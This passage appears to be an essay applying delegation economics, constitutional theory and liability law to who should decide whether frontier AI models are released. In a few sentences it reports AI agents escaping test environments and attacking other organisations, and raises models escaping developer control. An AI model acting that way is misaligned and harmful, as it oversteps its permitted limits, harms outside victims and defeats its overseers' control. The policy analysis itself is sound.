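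A developer might want the widest possible release even when a narrow one is right for its model. Hu and Lei (2022), in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, show how a principal can learn something even from such an agent. Suppose a narrow release is right for half of all models and a wide one for the other half. The right kind of release is worth 1 to the regulator, the wrong kind −3, and no release 0. The developer gets 2 from a wide release and 1 from a narrow one. Without information from the developer, the regulator would refuse everything. But if it commits to approving every narrow request and a random half of the wide ones, the developer expects 1 either way and has no reason to lie. The regulator then gains 0.75 on average. A real regulator could hardly refuse applications by lottery, but a tougher and less predictable review for wide releases might have a similar effect.

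### Yes-or-no decisions

In many release decisions, the only choice is whether the model goes on sale. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) found that in such yes-or-no decisions, delegating to an agent with a small bias is no better than listening to its advice. When the advice is informative, an uninformed principal follows it, so the result is the same. When the bias is too large for the advice to be informative, the principal does better to keep the decision and refuse.

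Suppose a developer will release any model with a risk of serious harm below 33 percent, while the regulator's threshold is 9 percent. (These are the thresholds from the earlier example, in which a safe release has a value of 1 to society and a harmful one has a value of -10.) The developer's tests show that 70 percent of its models have a risk of 1 percent, 20 percent have a risk of 20 percent, and 10 percent have a risk of 60 percent. The regulator cannot see the tests and knows only that the average risk is 10.7 percent, so without advice it would refuse every model. The developer asks to release the first two groups. Their average risk is 5.2 percent, so the regulator agrees, and the result is the same as if it had delegated the decision to the developer.

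Now suppose that only 50 percent of the models are in the safest group and 40 percent are in the middle one. The average risk of the models that the developer wants to release is 9.4 percent, and the regulator refuses them all. This loses the benefits of the safe models, but delegating to the developer would be slightly worse, with an average loss of 0.035 per candidate.

The difference from Dessein's result comes from the number of options. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) explains that on a continuous scale, any disagreement gives the principal a reason to adjust the agent's recommendation. A small disagreement does not justify overruling the agent when there are only a few distinct options.

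Garfagnini and colleagues also find that an agent too biased for its advice to be believed would gain by committing to a smaller bias. In the second case above, a developer that could credibly promise to submit only its safest group would get half of its models approved instead of none. A published safety framework could serve as that promise, provided the developer cannot quietly relax it.

If the regulator also has test results of its own, Garfagnini and colleagues find that it is better for the principal (here, the regulator) to listen to the agent (the developer) and then decide than to delegate the decision. Listening and then deciding is also strictly better than a vote in which both must say yes, because the agent's yes then takes effect only if the principal agrees, so the agent can be less careful. Their listening principal can accept a project that the agent advises against, but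 a regulator that holds only a veto cannot order a release. If all it hears from the developer is a request for approval, it is in the position of a voter under a unanimity rule.

### A veto in name only

The right to decide is worth little to someone who cannot tell a good proposal from a bad one. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a principal with formal authority and an agent each put effort into learning which project is best. If the principal succeeds, she chooses her own favourite. If only the agent succeeds, the agent has real authority, because the principal approves the agent's proposal. She expects it to be better than nothing and could easily pick something worse herself.

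Aghion and Tirole show that a principal who is overloaded or must decide urgently loses real authority to the agent. If CAISI had a veto, it would face both problems, because its budget is small and new models arrive quickly. Aghion and Tirole also observe that company directors who start studying a matter only when the documents arrive usually have to approve them for lack of time. For the same reason, a regulator would have to start work well before a developer submitted its model.

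But in the basic model, an ignorant principal is powerless only because every project the agent might seriously propose is at least harmless to her. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case where one possible project would harm the principal and the agent can supply verifiable evidence. The principal can then refuse to approve anything until the agent shows that its proposal is not the harmful one. A regulator with a veto can do the same if the developer bears the burden of proof, and it needs only enough skill to recognise adequate evidence.

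Formal authority also affects how much the parties learn. An agent that expects the principal to overrule it has less reason to investigate. If a regulator has a 60 percent chance of finding out for itself and imposing its own choice, the developer's research changes the outcome at most 40 percent of the time. Aghion and Tirole find that delegation therefore encourages the agent's initiative. They also find that an agent whose interests differ sharply from the principal's will withhold information that would make the principal's investigation easier. For instance, a developer might avoid telling a regulator with a veto where to look.

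The effect on effort can reverse when the agent already has a profitable project to propose. In another footnote, Aghion and Tirole add a project that pays the agent well without any investigation but harms the principal. A developer with a newly trained and possibly dangerous model is in much this position. Suppose releasing the model at once is worth 80 to the developer, and the best choice after thorough study is worth 100. A developer with the final say gains only 20 from the study. If a regulator refuses all unstudied releases and has only a 10 percent chance of discovering the best course itself, the developer gains 90 from the study.

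*Delegation and Incentives* (Bester and Krähmer, 2007) finds that accounting for the agent's effort makes delegation less attractive. In its model, delegation is never optimal if the agent has limited liability, as does any company that cannot pay for the harm it causes. The fear that a veto would discourage research therefore applies much more to research that improves a product than to research into whether the product is dangerous.

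### How well the assumptions fit frontier models

In most of these models, the principal knows the size of the agent's bias. A regulator does not know a developer's bias, which can change with the company's finances and its rivals' progress. Uncertainty increases the average loss from delegation, because that loss rises with the square of the bias. If the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, the average loss is 0.020, twice the loss from a known bias of 0.1. Garfagnini and colleagues cite earlier work by Ottaviani showing that listening beats delegation in Sobel and Crawford's model when the principal is unsure of the bias.

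The standard model also assumes that the agent knows the truth. Developers know a good deal about their models, but OpenAI and Anthropic presumably did not expect their agents to break out of test environments and attack other organisations. Garfagnini and colleagues cite research in which the agent knows only part of the truth. In that case, it is unclear whether listening to the agent or delegating to it is better, even when the agent's bias is small.

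Tests and access let outsiders verify some of a frontier developer's claims, so the assumption that nobody can check what the agent says is too strong. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Sobel and Crawford's approach with an older one, due to Grossman and Milgrom, in which agents can withhold information but cannot lie. A regulator in that situation can treat every missing result as a bad one, which gives a developer with good results a reason to publish them. This works only if the regulator knows which results ought to exist, because a developer that never ran a test has nothing to withhold. A developer can also prove that a model has a dangerous capability by demonstrating it, but proving that the model lacks one is harder. Penalties for false statements also make lying costly, although California's maximum fine is small relative to the size of the companies it applies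 to.

Developers also return with a new AI model every few months, whereas the basic delegation models cover a single decision. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, study a principal who repeatedly makes the same kind of decision with a series of agents, each present only briefly. The best arrangements resemble familiar ones, including keeping all decisions at the centre and letting agents decide freely up to a threshold. A frontier developer has more reason to be honest than those agents, because a regulator that catches it in a false claim can distrust its next submission. This incentive depends on the regulator being able to find out whether a claim was false. A regulator can learn from experience whether a developer understated how much its models help with phishing, but not whether it understated a risk of catastrophe that has yet to occur.

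The standard example fits least well when a model could harm outsiders. It assumes the same bias for every model, but a developer that pays for only part of the damage disagrees most with the public about the models that could do the most damage. *Countervailing Conflicts of Interest in Delegation Games* (Chiba and Leong, 2023) examines an agent that bears none of a project's costs. Such an agent always goes ahead with some project, however much it costs the principal, and full delegation to it is never the best arrangement.

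Squared losses also treat too much access and too little as equally bad. If too much access were instead ten times as bad as the same amount of too little, a regulator that learned nothing would set access at about 0.24 for every model. It would do better this way than by delegating once the developer's bias passed about 0.14, compared with 0.29 when the two errors are equally bad. Dessein's case for trusting the better-informed party is therefore much stronger for ordinary product decisions, where the developer bears most of the harm from its own mistakes, than for the catastrophic risks that concern advocates of a veto.

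## How constitutional theory argues about which institution judges better

Economists' models of delegation assume a principal already has the right to decide. Constitutional lawyers also argue about who should have that right. In the United States and many other countries, courts can refuse to enforce laws that elected legislatures pass. This power, called judicial review, is an outside veto, because judges can stop a statute but ordinarily cannot enact one. Scholars have disputed for more than a century whether judges answer the underlying questions better than legislators do, and whether judges should have the last word even if they do.

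### Stopping only clear mistakes

The best-known rule for restraining this veto comes from *The Origin and Scope of the American Doctrine of Constitutional Law*, an 1893 article by the Harvard law professor James Bradley Thayer. Conservative lawyers were then urging courts to strike down new economic regulation. Thayer answered that a court may disregard a statute only when legislators have "not merely made a mistake, but have made a very clear one." Under this rule, a judge who thinks a law unconstitutional must still uphold it if a rational legislator could have thought it constitutional. Moyn and Stern (2025) regard the rule as canonical in debates about how far Congress may go against the judiciary.

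A legislature must decide that the constitution allows a law before passing it, and Thayer thought judges owe that decision respect. He didn't claim that legislators read constitutions better than judges do. He thought that constitutions often permit more than one reading, and that governing involves practical choices that courts should leave alone. As Fallon (2008) recounts in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, Thayer also expected legislators to think less seriously about rights if courts stood ready to correct them. A developer could likewise check less carefully because it expects a regulator to look.

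Law & Liberty's *Why Thayer is Clearly Mistaken about Judicial Restraint* objects that Thayer misunderstood the early court cases he relied on. This objection matters to an American judge deciding whether Thayer's rule is good law, but anyone designing a new reviewer can assess the rule by its effects.

Those effects can be large for a mediocre reviewer. The weaker reviewer in the earlier example stopped 30 percent of the harmful models and 10 percent of the safe ones, and lost 0.038 per model. If the same reviewer acted only when the danger was plain, and so stopped 15 percent of the harmful models and 1 percent of the safe ones, it would gain 0.030 − 0.010 = 0.020 per model, even though it stopped half as many harmful models.

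The rule works well if the reviewer makes most of its mistakes in doubtful cases, but badly if the worst dangers remain doubtful until they happen, which may be true of a model that could escape its developer's control. Thayer also thought the people's main protection against bad laws lay outside the courts. Voters can replace a legislature and have a bad law repealed, but nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public.

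### Matching questions to institutions

In the 1950s two other Harvard professors, Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, compiled *The Legal Process*, some 1,400 pages of teaching materials about which institutions should regulate which kinds of conduct. They thought that each institution's procedures suit it to some questions and not others. A court hears evidence and argument from two sides and must give reasons, which helps it apply a principle to a dispute. A legislature can hold inquiries, bargain and spend money, which helps it make policy for everyone. They also held that a decision properly reached by the institution in charge should bind even people who think it wrong, until it is properly changed.

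Kennedy (2021), in *Utopian Rationalism in American Legal Thought*, notes that Hart and Sacks treated private parties who order their own affairs as the most important lawmakers. Hart and Sacks analysed a court's relations with these parties in the same way as its relations with agencies and legislatures. On this approach, a company's decision about its own product has some authority from the start, and one must then ask when another institution should interfere with it.

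A decision to release a frontier model combines questions that suit different institutions. Experiments can test whether the model helps an amateur grow a dangerous pathogen, and the institution best suited to run them is one with access to the model, biologists and the freedom to report bad news. Even a developer that is much better at this testing has no obvious advantage in judging how much risk of an epidemic people should accept in return for better software, because no experiment can settle that.

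A choice between institutions can go wrong when someone compares a real one with an ideal one. Komesar argued in *In Search of a General Approach to Legal Analysis* (1981) that every legal decision involves a choice among imperfect institutions, and that the aim is to find the "best, or least imperfect" one. A list of things that officials do badly, such as Castro's, therefore doesn't justify leaving release to developers unless developers would do better. An argument for a regulator likewise needs more than a list of developers' temptations.

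According to Komesar's later book, *Imperfect Alternatives* (1994), politics takes in far more information than courts do but carries a greater risk of bias, while courts' rules of procedure reduce distortion by shutting out information. Developers and regulators differ in much the same way, because developers know more and have more to gain.

Shaffer (2013) calls comparative institutional analysis empty unless someone studies how real institutions work in particular contexts, including how power and inequality affect them. By that standard, advocates of an American veto have to defend the judgment of CAISI on its present budget, or of a successor that Congress would plausibly fund, while opponents have to defend the judgment of developers under their present competitive pressure.

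### Choosing when nobody has measured the institutions

*Interpretation and Institutions* (Sunstein and Vermeule, 2003) begins with a hypothetical dispute about a food colouring. An old statute bans any colour additive that "causes cancer." New instruments can detect such weak carcinogens that many additives now fall under the ban, although some pose about the same risk as eating two peanuts with the legally permitted level of aflatoxin, a natural poison. A company asks a court to make an exception, and the government wants it to apply the statute as written.

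Sunstein and Vermeule argue that general ideas about democracy or legitimacy cannot settle this case. In an earlier version of the article (Sunstein and Vermeule 2002), they ask instead how actual judges would use each method of reading statutes and how public and private institutions would respond. If judges are bad at telling trivial risks from serious ones, the literal reading may do less harm overall, even though it sometimes gives silly results. Sunstein and Vermeule hope that people with different ideals could agree on a method once they knew enough about the institutions. They also accuse earlier theorists, including Hart and Sacks, of overlooking such considerations.

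The threshold of 10^26 operations in the state AI laws involves a similar choice. It is a rough proxy, but an official can apply it without judging how dangerous a model is. Case-by-case assessment would improve on it only if the assessors were good enough.

Richard Posner, a federal judge and legal scholar, answered in *Reply* that Sunstein and Vermeule were right that institutions matter, but that the point was obvious and earlier scholars had not neglected it. He also complained that they demanded rigorous evidence while praising literal interpretation without offering any, and suggested no feasible way to study institutions better. The same complaint applies to much of the argument about frontier models, since neither side has measured how often regulators and developers err.

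In *Judging Under Uncertainty* (2006), Vermeule later tried to show how to choose without such measurements. *Judicial Interpretation in the Cost-Benefit Crucible* (Siegel, 2007) summarises his argument that nobody knows whether elaborate methods of interpretation, such as studying the legislative debates behind a statute, bring judges closer to the right answer, but these methods certainly take up time and make the law harder to predict. Vermeule concludes that courts should drop them and enforce only clear and specific texts. They should accept the executive's reading of ambiguous statutes and leave the meaning of open-ended constitutional provisions to the legislature. American courts would then stop enforcing freedom of speech, due process and equal protection. According to *From First-Best to Least-Worst* (Goradia, 2025), Vermeule even contends that the Supreme Court was wrong to rule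 against racially segregated schools in *Brown v. Board of Education*.

An unknown benefit can still have a positive expected value. A similar argument against reviewing frontier models, that the delay is certain and the benefit is unknown, is therefore not enough to reject a review. Suppose the delay from a review does 0.02 of harm per model, and the review's other effects are equally likely to have any value from −0.05 to 0.05. These effects average zero, so dropping the review is a gain of 0.02. If the range were −0.05 to 0.15, they would average 0.05 and the review would be worth having, even though its effects would be more uncertain. Vermeule's conclusion therefore depends on a guess that the average is close to zero.

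Siegel disputes that guess. Nobody can measure the value of the methods precisely, but he sees reasons to think it is positive, since judges are well placed to notice when a statute's wording fails to do what was intended and to check officials who enlarge their own powers. He also doubts that abandoning the methods would save as much as Vermeule thinks, because other judges might keep using them and the costs might reappear elsewhere in the legal system. Abolishing a review of frontier models could similarly shift costs to hospitals and banks, if each then had to run its own tests.

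Goradia accepts Vermeule's pessimism about judges and extends it to officials. An agency has political reasons to interpret the limits of its own power loosely, and judges have much less reason to. Goradia concludes that judicial review of officials is the least bad arrangement, even if the officials know more. If his reasoning is right, someone who distrusts regulators because of their incentives should also ask about the incentives of the developers who would decide instead.

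### Two vetoes instead of one better judge

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006) that the elected legislature should have the last word when it is unclear which institution judges better. He opposes what he calls strong judicial review, in which courts can refuse to apply a statute or strike it down. In weak review, a court can declare that a statute threatens rights but must still enforce it.

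The argument applies to a society that meets four conditions:

1. Its democratic institutions work reasonably well.
2. So do its courts.
3. Most of its people take individual rights seriously.
4. They disagree, reasonably, about what those rights are.

Waldron finds no good reason to expect courts to protect rights better in such a society. He considers the claim that judges reason more carefully because they must publish their reasons, and replies that those reasons are mostly about texts and precedents. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Roe v. Wade*, which established a constitutional right to abortion, ran to fifty pages but gave only a few paragraphs to the moral questions. Britain's Parliament debated abortion, homosexuality and the death penalty seriously in the 1960s, and reformed the law on all three. American courts struck down about 170 labour statutes between 1880 and 1935.

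Waldron finds the comparison of results inconclusive, so he turns to the fairness of the process. He argues that people who lose a vote have a reason to accept the outcome because everyone had an equal say. Strong judicial review removes that reason by giving the final decision to a majority of a few unelected judges.

Fallon concedes, for the sake of argument, that courts are no better than legislatures at identifying rights, but he denies that this settles the matter, because a society can ask both to protect rights and let either stop a law. An American federal jury must be unanimous to convict, though a majority vote and a lower standard of proof would produce more correct verdicts. The system accepts more errors in total because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. When one kind of error is worse than the other, a second veto can be worthwhile even if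 its holder is no better a judge, as in the earlier calculation of the external body's veto.

Fallon is open about the premises that his argument needs, and each has a counterpart for AI:

| Fallon's premise | Counterpart for frontier models |
|---|---|
| Courts notice some violations of rights that legislatures miss | The regulator notices some dangers that developers miss |
| Passing laws threatens rights more than not passing them | Releasing models does more serious harm than withholding them |
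| Some rights deserve more protection than others | Some harms, such as mass deaths, deserve more protection than others |
| Courts can review laws in a way that prevents more moral harm than it causes | The veto prevents more harm than it causes through mistaken refusals |

He doesn't try to prove these premises, and calls the last one a very large assumption. He also gives examples that count against the second. In *Dred Scott* (1857), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not forbid slavery in the federal territories, so the veto protected a terrible injustice. A veto over AI could similarly keep a bad situation in place if it stopped a model that would have found and fixed security flaws before criminals used them.

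Fallon makes an exception where fundamental rights conflict, so that protecting one person's right more means protecting another's less. In such cases he would have courts defer heavily or stay out altogether. A frontier model that could speed up the search for medicines and also help someone make a biological weapon puts lives at stake on both sides. Someone has to estimate how many lives would be lost under each choice, because the principle that deaths matter more than profits doesn't help decide between them.

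Fallon's case for a second veto does not justify adding vetoes indefinitely, because mistaken refusals also do harm. He argues that another veto is most useful when its holder notices something the others tend to overlook. Courts qualify, in his view, because they see how a law works in concrete cases and because their training makes them attentive to rights as people have historically understood them. A regulator that tended to overlook the same things as the developer would not qualify.

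Hutchinson (2009) objects to both writers. He doubts that there are reliable grounds for calling any decision about rights correct. Without such grounds, he argues, every argument about outcomes rests on an argument about process. His doubt applies to only part of the AI question. Whether a model can break into a hospital's network has a correct answer that testers can often find, so it makes sense to ask who finds it more reliably. How much risk people should accept is much more like the questions about rights that Hutchinson has in mind.

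Rosalind Dixon replies to Waldron with a qualified defence of weak review, based on its outcomes. Testing by AISI and CAISI is somewhat like weak review, except that weak review returns the final decision to an elected legislature, while a warning from AISI or CAISI goes back to the company that wants to sell the model.

### Judging one's own case

The maxim that no one should be judge in their own case has a long history in law. In *Bonham's Case* (1610), an English court held that a college of physicians with statutory powers to punish unlicensed doctors could not be both judge and party. American courts still cite the maxim. A developer that decides whether its own product is safe enough to sell seems to clearly violate it.

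Vermeule (2012) argues in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* that the maxim "no one should be a judge in their own case" is a misleading half-truth. Sometimes no impartial judge exists. For example, judges rule on the limits of their own powers, but if legislators did this instead, they would be ruling on the powers of a rival institution. An AI regulator might not be impartial either, since its budget and standing could depend on how dangerous people believe AI to be.

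In other cases an impartial judge is available but knows less. Modern courts keep people who already know about a case off the jury, whereas medieval English courts chose jurors from the neighbourhood. Legislators who draw their own electoral districts have an obvious conflict of interest, but they also know those districts better than almost anyone. Vermeule observes that the people with the most at stake have the strongest reason to inform themselves, so choosing a judge with no stake tends to mean choosing one who knows little.

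American law often accepts an institution's bias in order to keep its knowledge. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a state medical board could investigate a doctor, bring charges and then decide the case, much as the college of physicians had wanted to do in 1610. The Supreme Court allowed this, saying that a constitutional ban on combining these roles would invalidate too many procedures that were working well.

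Vermeule also describes local tennis tournaments, where players in the early rounds call their own lines because referees cost too much. Each player depends on the other's honesty, which keeps most calls fair at first. Near the end of a match, few points are left in which to retaliate, and the calls become blatantly selfish. Rival AI developers might similarly restrain one another while each expected to need the others' good faith. That restraint would be weakest when one thought it was about to take a decisive lead.

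Self-judging can still do harm. Vermeule wants designers to ask how much another safeguard would add to those already in place, and to accept some bias and some ignorance rather than eliminate either completely. He also points out that there are remedies other than taking the decision away from the interested party. The 1787 convention that drafted the US Constitution let each house of Congress expel its own members but, on James Madison's proposal, required a two-thirds vote so that a bare majority could not purge its opponents. It also let presidents pardon traitors, even though a president might be one of the plotters, partly because Congress could still impeach him.

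A legislature could copy either device for AI. It could leave the release decision with the developer but require approval from two thirds of the board, or from directors who hold no shares in the company, or it could punish bad releases afterwards. Punishment is weaker against catastrophes. Impeachment limits the damage a corrupt president can do with pardons, but punishing a developer can't limit the harm from a dangerous model once thousands of people have copies.

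A veto is also a compromise of this kind. The developer makes the first judgement and someone with less to gain makes a second, although the developer may still disguise some of what it knows to avoid a refusal.

### Better judgement and the right to decide

Even if developers were better judges of frontier models than any regulator could be, they might still lack the right to decide. A surgeon usually knows better than the patient whether an operation is worth the risk, but the patient decides because the patient bears the consequences. People who bear a risk can have a claim to decide about it even if an expert would judge it better.

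In the earlier example, strangers bore 8 of the 10 units of loss from a harmful release. This gives them a strong claim to a say in whether the release happens, whether or not they are good at evaluating models. Waldron's defence of legislatures is similar. He argues mainly that citizens are entitled to an equal voice in decisions about their rights, even though their representatives sometimes get the answer wrong.

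Competence also affects legitimacy, though. Waldron allows that courts might overcome the democratic objection if they were likely to decide much better. Fallon goes further and argues that democratic approval is only one source of legitimacy. Protecting important rights well also gives people reason to respect an institution, so a court that does this can make the whole system more legitimate. By the same reasoning, a regulator that was very bad at recognising dangerous models would have a weaker claim to obedience, even if the legislature had created it properly.

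The claims of people who bear the risk also don't always favour refusing to allow a model's training or release. Patients waiting for a treatment that a model might help to find would bear the consequences of a mistaken refusal. Many of the people at risk from an American model live in other countries and have no vote in American elections, so a US regulator can represent them only indirectly.

The public cannot vote on every release, so it has to leave the decision to someone, and competence matters again in choosing whom. In the delegation models, the public is the principal, and it can give the decision to a regulator, leave it to the developers or divide it between them. Developers' superior knowledge may be a good reason to leave it with them. But a legislature that does so can change its mind later, and the developers would have no ground for complaint merely because they know more.

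### From legislatures to companies

Fallon's argument for a second veto applies easily to a company, because it requires only that two institutions notice different things and that one kind of error be worse than the other. It may fit a company better than a legislature. A legislature can err by passing bad laws or by failing to pass good ones, and a veto corrects only the first error. A developer earns money from a frontier model mainly by releasing it, so it probably errs more often by releasing models it shouldn't, which a veto can correct. But a developer won't always lean towards release, because it also has a reputation to lose, and Anthropic restricted Mythos without any legal obligation to do so.

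Thayer's argument for deference is much harder to apply to AI developers. He wanted judges to respect the legislature's view because the constitution had given the legislature the job of forming that view, and because voters could hold it responsible. A developer has no electoral mandate, and its directors answer to shareholders who profit from a release. A regulator might still have good reason, such as its own lack of skill, to stop only clear mistakes, but it wouldn't owe the company the respect that Thayer thought judges owed to Congress.

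Waldron's objection doesn't support developers either. He complains that a few judges can overrule the representatives of millions of citizens. A regulator with a statutory veto would overrule a company's managers, using authority that elected legislators had given it. But if the government stops a release without such a statute, a similar concern applies, because officials are making a decision that the legislature never assigned to them. Waldron accepts that courts may hold officials to the limits of their legal authority.

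Hart and Sacks offer developers more support, since they took private decisions seriously without requiring that anyone had voted for them. The case for respecting such decisions is strongest when everyone affected has agreed to them, as a buyer and a seller do. This is roughly true when a company chooses a price or a feature, but the victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic have made no agreement with the developer.

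A regulator lacks some of a court's advantages. One of Fallon's main reasons for trusting judges with a veto is that they often see a law after it has taken effect and had consequences that legislators did not foresee. A regulator that reviews a frontier model before release has no such hindsight. With its power to request a recall, the European Commission is closer to a court's position, because it can wait to see how people use a model.

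## How regulatory theory and administrative law treat superior knowledge

Judges hearing a lawsuit over an accident have hindsight that a reviewer before release lacks. A legislature could rely on courts alone, letting developers release models on their own judgement and making them pay for any harm. The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in a law journal in 1984) compares this arrangement with safety rules that apply before any harm occurs. It considers four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm could pay for it, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

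### Shavell's four factors

A company tends to know better than an official what its product is good for and what a precaution would cost, which is usually a reason to prefer liability to regulation. Suppose a safeguard would reduce the expected harm from each of two companies' models by $4 million, but would cost the first company $1 million and the second $6 million. A regulator that cannot tell the companies apart can require the safeguard from both, for a net gain of $1 million, or from neither. If each company had to pay for all the harm it caused, only the first would install the safeguard, and the net gain would be $3 million.

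Shavell recognised that officials can know more when learning about a risk takes special expertise or a large investment. A developer knows how its model behaves, but an intelligence agency may know which groups are trying to make a biological weapon. The first factor therefore favours the developer's judgement of what a model can do and what safeguards cost, but less clearly its judgement of how likely someone is to misuse the model.

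The second factor, ability to pay, can reverse the result. If the two companies could pay for only a fifth of the harm, the safeguard would save each of them $0.8 million in expected damages, so neither would install it. Applying the crude rule to both would then be better than liability, even though the regulator knew no more than before. For frontier models, developers' ability to pay depends on the size of the harm. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion in damage, which the largest developers could pay, but a severe pandemic could cost more than any company is worth.

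The type of liability matters too. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied companies whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 billion and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent, saving society $10 billion on average. Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm however careful it was. A developer worth $150 billion would save only 1 percent of $150 billion, or $1.5 billion, by installing the safeguard. That is less than the safeguard costs, so the developer would do without it. Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if it was careless. Installing the safeguard would free it from liability and save it 2 percent of $150 billion, or $3 billion. A negligence rule can therefore motivate a company that could never pay for the whole catastrophe, but only if a court can tell which safeguards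 a careful developer would have used.

Shavell's third factor is the chance that nobody sues. Victims of a cyberattack may never learn that an AI model helped the attacker, let alone which one. If the developer published the model's weights, it may have no record of the attack either. Even when victims can identify the model, the developer can argue that a criminal caused the harm. This factor also favours control before release, though it applies less to accidents like the escapes of summer 2026, which the victims could trace.

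Liability is generally cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts examine conduct only after harm, while a regulator examines everyone. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, adds that courts should therefore tend to examine each case in more detail. But the cost advantage is small when only a few companies build frontier models. The $100 million a year that Sexton wants for CAISI is about 0.15 percent of the $67.9 billion in annual cyber harm that Anterola and colleagues estimated. Delay to useful models is probably a much bigger drawback of a review than the expense of testers' salaries.

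In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) found that neither liability nor regulation controls risk properly alone. The regulator knows too little, and companies discount the threat of a lawsuit because they might not be sued or might be unable to pay. He concluded that using both is generally better. For frontier models, that could mean limiting a regulator's veto to dangers whose damage no company could pay for, and leaving ordinary faults to the courts.

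### Using the developer's knowledge through tort law

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues for relying more on liability, and for making it strict, because a plaintiff claiming negligence normally has to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. Nobody yet knows which precautions would make a very capable model safe, and sometimes the only adequate one may be not to release it. A strictly liable developer has to work that out for itself, and has a reason to use everything it knows, including things it would never tell a regulator. The problem of vague or exaggerated reports disappears, because the developer doesn't need anyone's approval.

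To deter harms too large for a developer to pay for, Weil would have courts award punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) when a smaller accident shows that the developer risked a much larger one. Suppose a type of failure has a 1 percent chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 0.01 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The catastrophe adds $100 million to the expected loss, but no court could collect $1 trillion afterwards. Adding $10 billion to the damages for the smaller accident would give the developer the right incentive, because a 1 percent chance of paying $10 billion also has an expected cost of $100 million.

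But a court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. If the true chance were 0.001 percent, the right addition would be $1 billion instead of $10 billion, and a jury has no obvious way to choose between them. So Weil's proposal makes good use of the developer's knowledge before release but requires expert judgement of the risk afterwards. It also depends on smaller accidents happening before a catastrophe does.

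Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. Because insurers risk their own money, they have a reason to test models and charge more for riskier ones. A developer could not legally release a model that no insurer would cover. Insurers would have a stronger financial reason than officials to avoid approving an unsafe model, and they would lose a premium each time they refused a safe one. But insurers have limited assets too, and they would need to understand frontier models well enough to set a price.

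### Buying oversight from private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, begin *Regulatory Markets* (2023) with the premise that legislatures and regulators lack the specialised knowledge to turn the public's demands into good rules for AI. They don't conclude that developers should regulate themselves, because companies don't answer to the public. They propose a division of the work:

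1. The government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum rate of a certain kind of accident.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show that their methods achieve those results.
3. Every developer must buy the services of one of these regulators and follow its rules.
4. The private regulators compete for customers, which gives them a reason to find cheaper and better methods.
5. The government checks the results and can withdraw a regulator's licence.

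The government would choose the release threshold and leave the technical work to others, a division similar to the FRONTIER Act's.

Developers would want the most lenient regulator available, so the scheme depends heavily on the government noticing bad results. This is feasible for frequent harms such as fraud but much harder for rare catastrophes. Suppose the target is at most one catastrophe per 1,000 models, but a lax private regulator approves models that cause one per 100. If it approves 20 models a year, it has an 82 percent chance of getting through its first year without a catastrophe. The government would therefore have to judge the regulator's methods instead of its results, which would require much of the expertise that Hadfield and Clark think the government lacks.

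### What remains of deference to agencies

If a legislature creates an expert regulator, people harmed by the regulator's decisions will sue. Judges, who know less than the experts, then have to decide how far to trust them.

For forty years, American courts followed a rule from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). If a statute was clear, the court applied it. If it was ambiguous, the court accepted any reasonable interpretation by the agency in charge. The Supreme Court's two main reasons were that judges are not experts in the field and that agencies have a stronger right to decide because they answer to an elected president.

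Vermeule defended such deference in *Law's Abnegation* (2016). According to a critical review published by the Federalist Society, he thinks a judge's second look often adds too little to justify its delay and expense, because interpreting a complex regulatory statute involves policy choices and predictions that agencies make better. He accepts a greater risk of official abuse in return for faster and better-informed government. The reviewer answers that if the Constitution requires judges to interpret the law independently, they cannot give that duty away merely because they find the agency's reasons convincing.

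In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Herring fishermen had challenged a rule that made them pay for government observers on their boats. The majority held that the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs how courts review agency actions, requires judges to decide questions of law for themselves. It also claimed that courts, not agencies, are skilled at resolving ambiguities in statutes. Justice Elena Kagan replied in her dissent that many of these ambiguities are really technical or policy questions. At the hearing, she had used a future AI statute as an example, since Congress could not foresee what such a law would have to cover.

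*Loper Bright* did not end deference on other matters:

| The agency's judgement | How a federal court treats it | Example for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of an ambiguous statute | Decides for itself, but may find the agency's reasoning persuasive | Whether a power over "release" covers use inside the company |
| A choice that the statute leaves to the agency | Decides how far the power extends, then accepts a reasoned choice within it | Which risks are "unreasonable," if Congress lets the agency define the word |
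| Findings of fact | Accepts them if adequate evidence supports them | Whether a model completed a simulated attack |
| Policy | Accepts it if the agency considered what mattered and explained itself | How long a review should last |
| Scientific prediction at the limits of knowledge | Defers most of all | How likely a model is to help someone make a weapon |

*Loper Bright* also left in place a narrower rule under which courts sometimes defer to an agency's interpretation of its own regulations.

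The last row comes from *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release nothing harmful. Nobody could prove this, and an appeals court had rejected the rule. The Supreme Court reinstated it, saying that judges must generally be most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its special expertise "at the frontiers of science." The Court relied on the same principle in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a year after *Loper Bright*.

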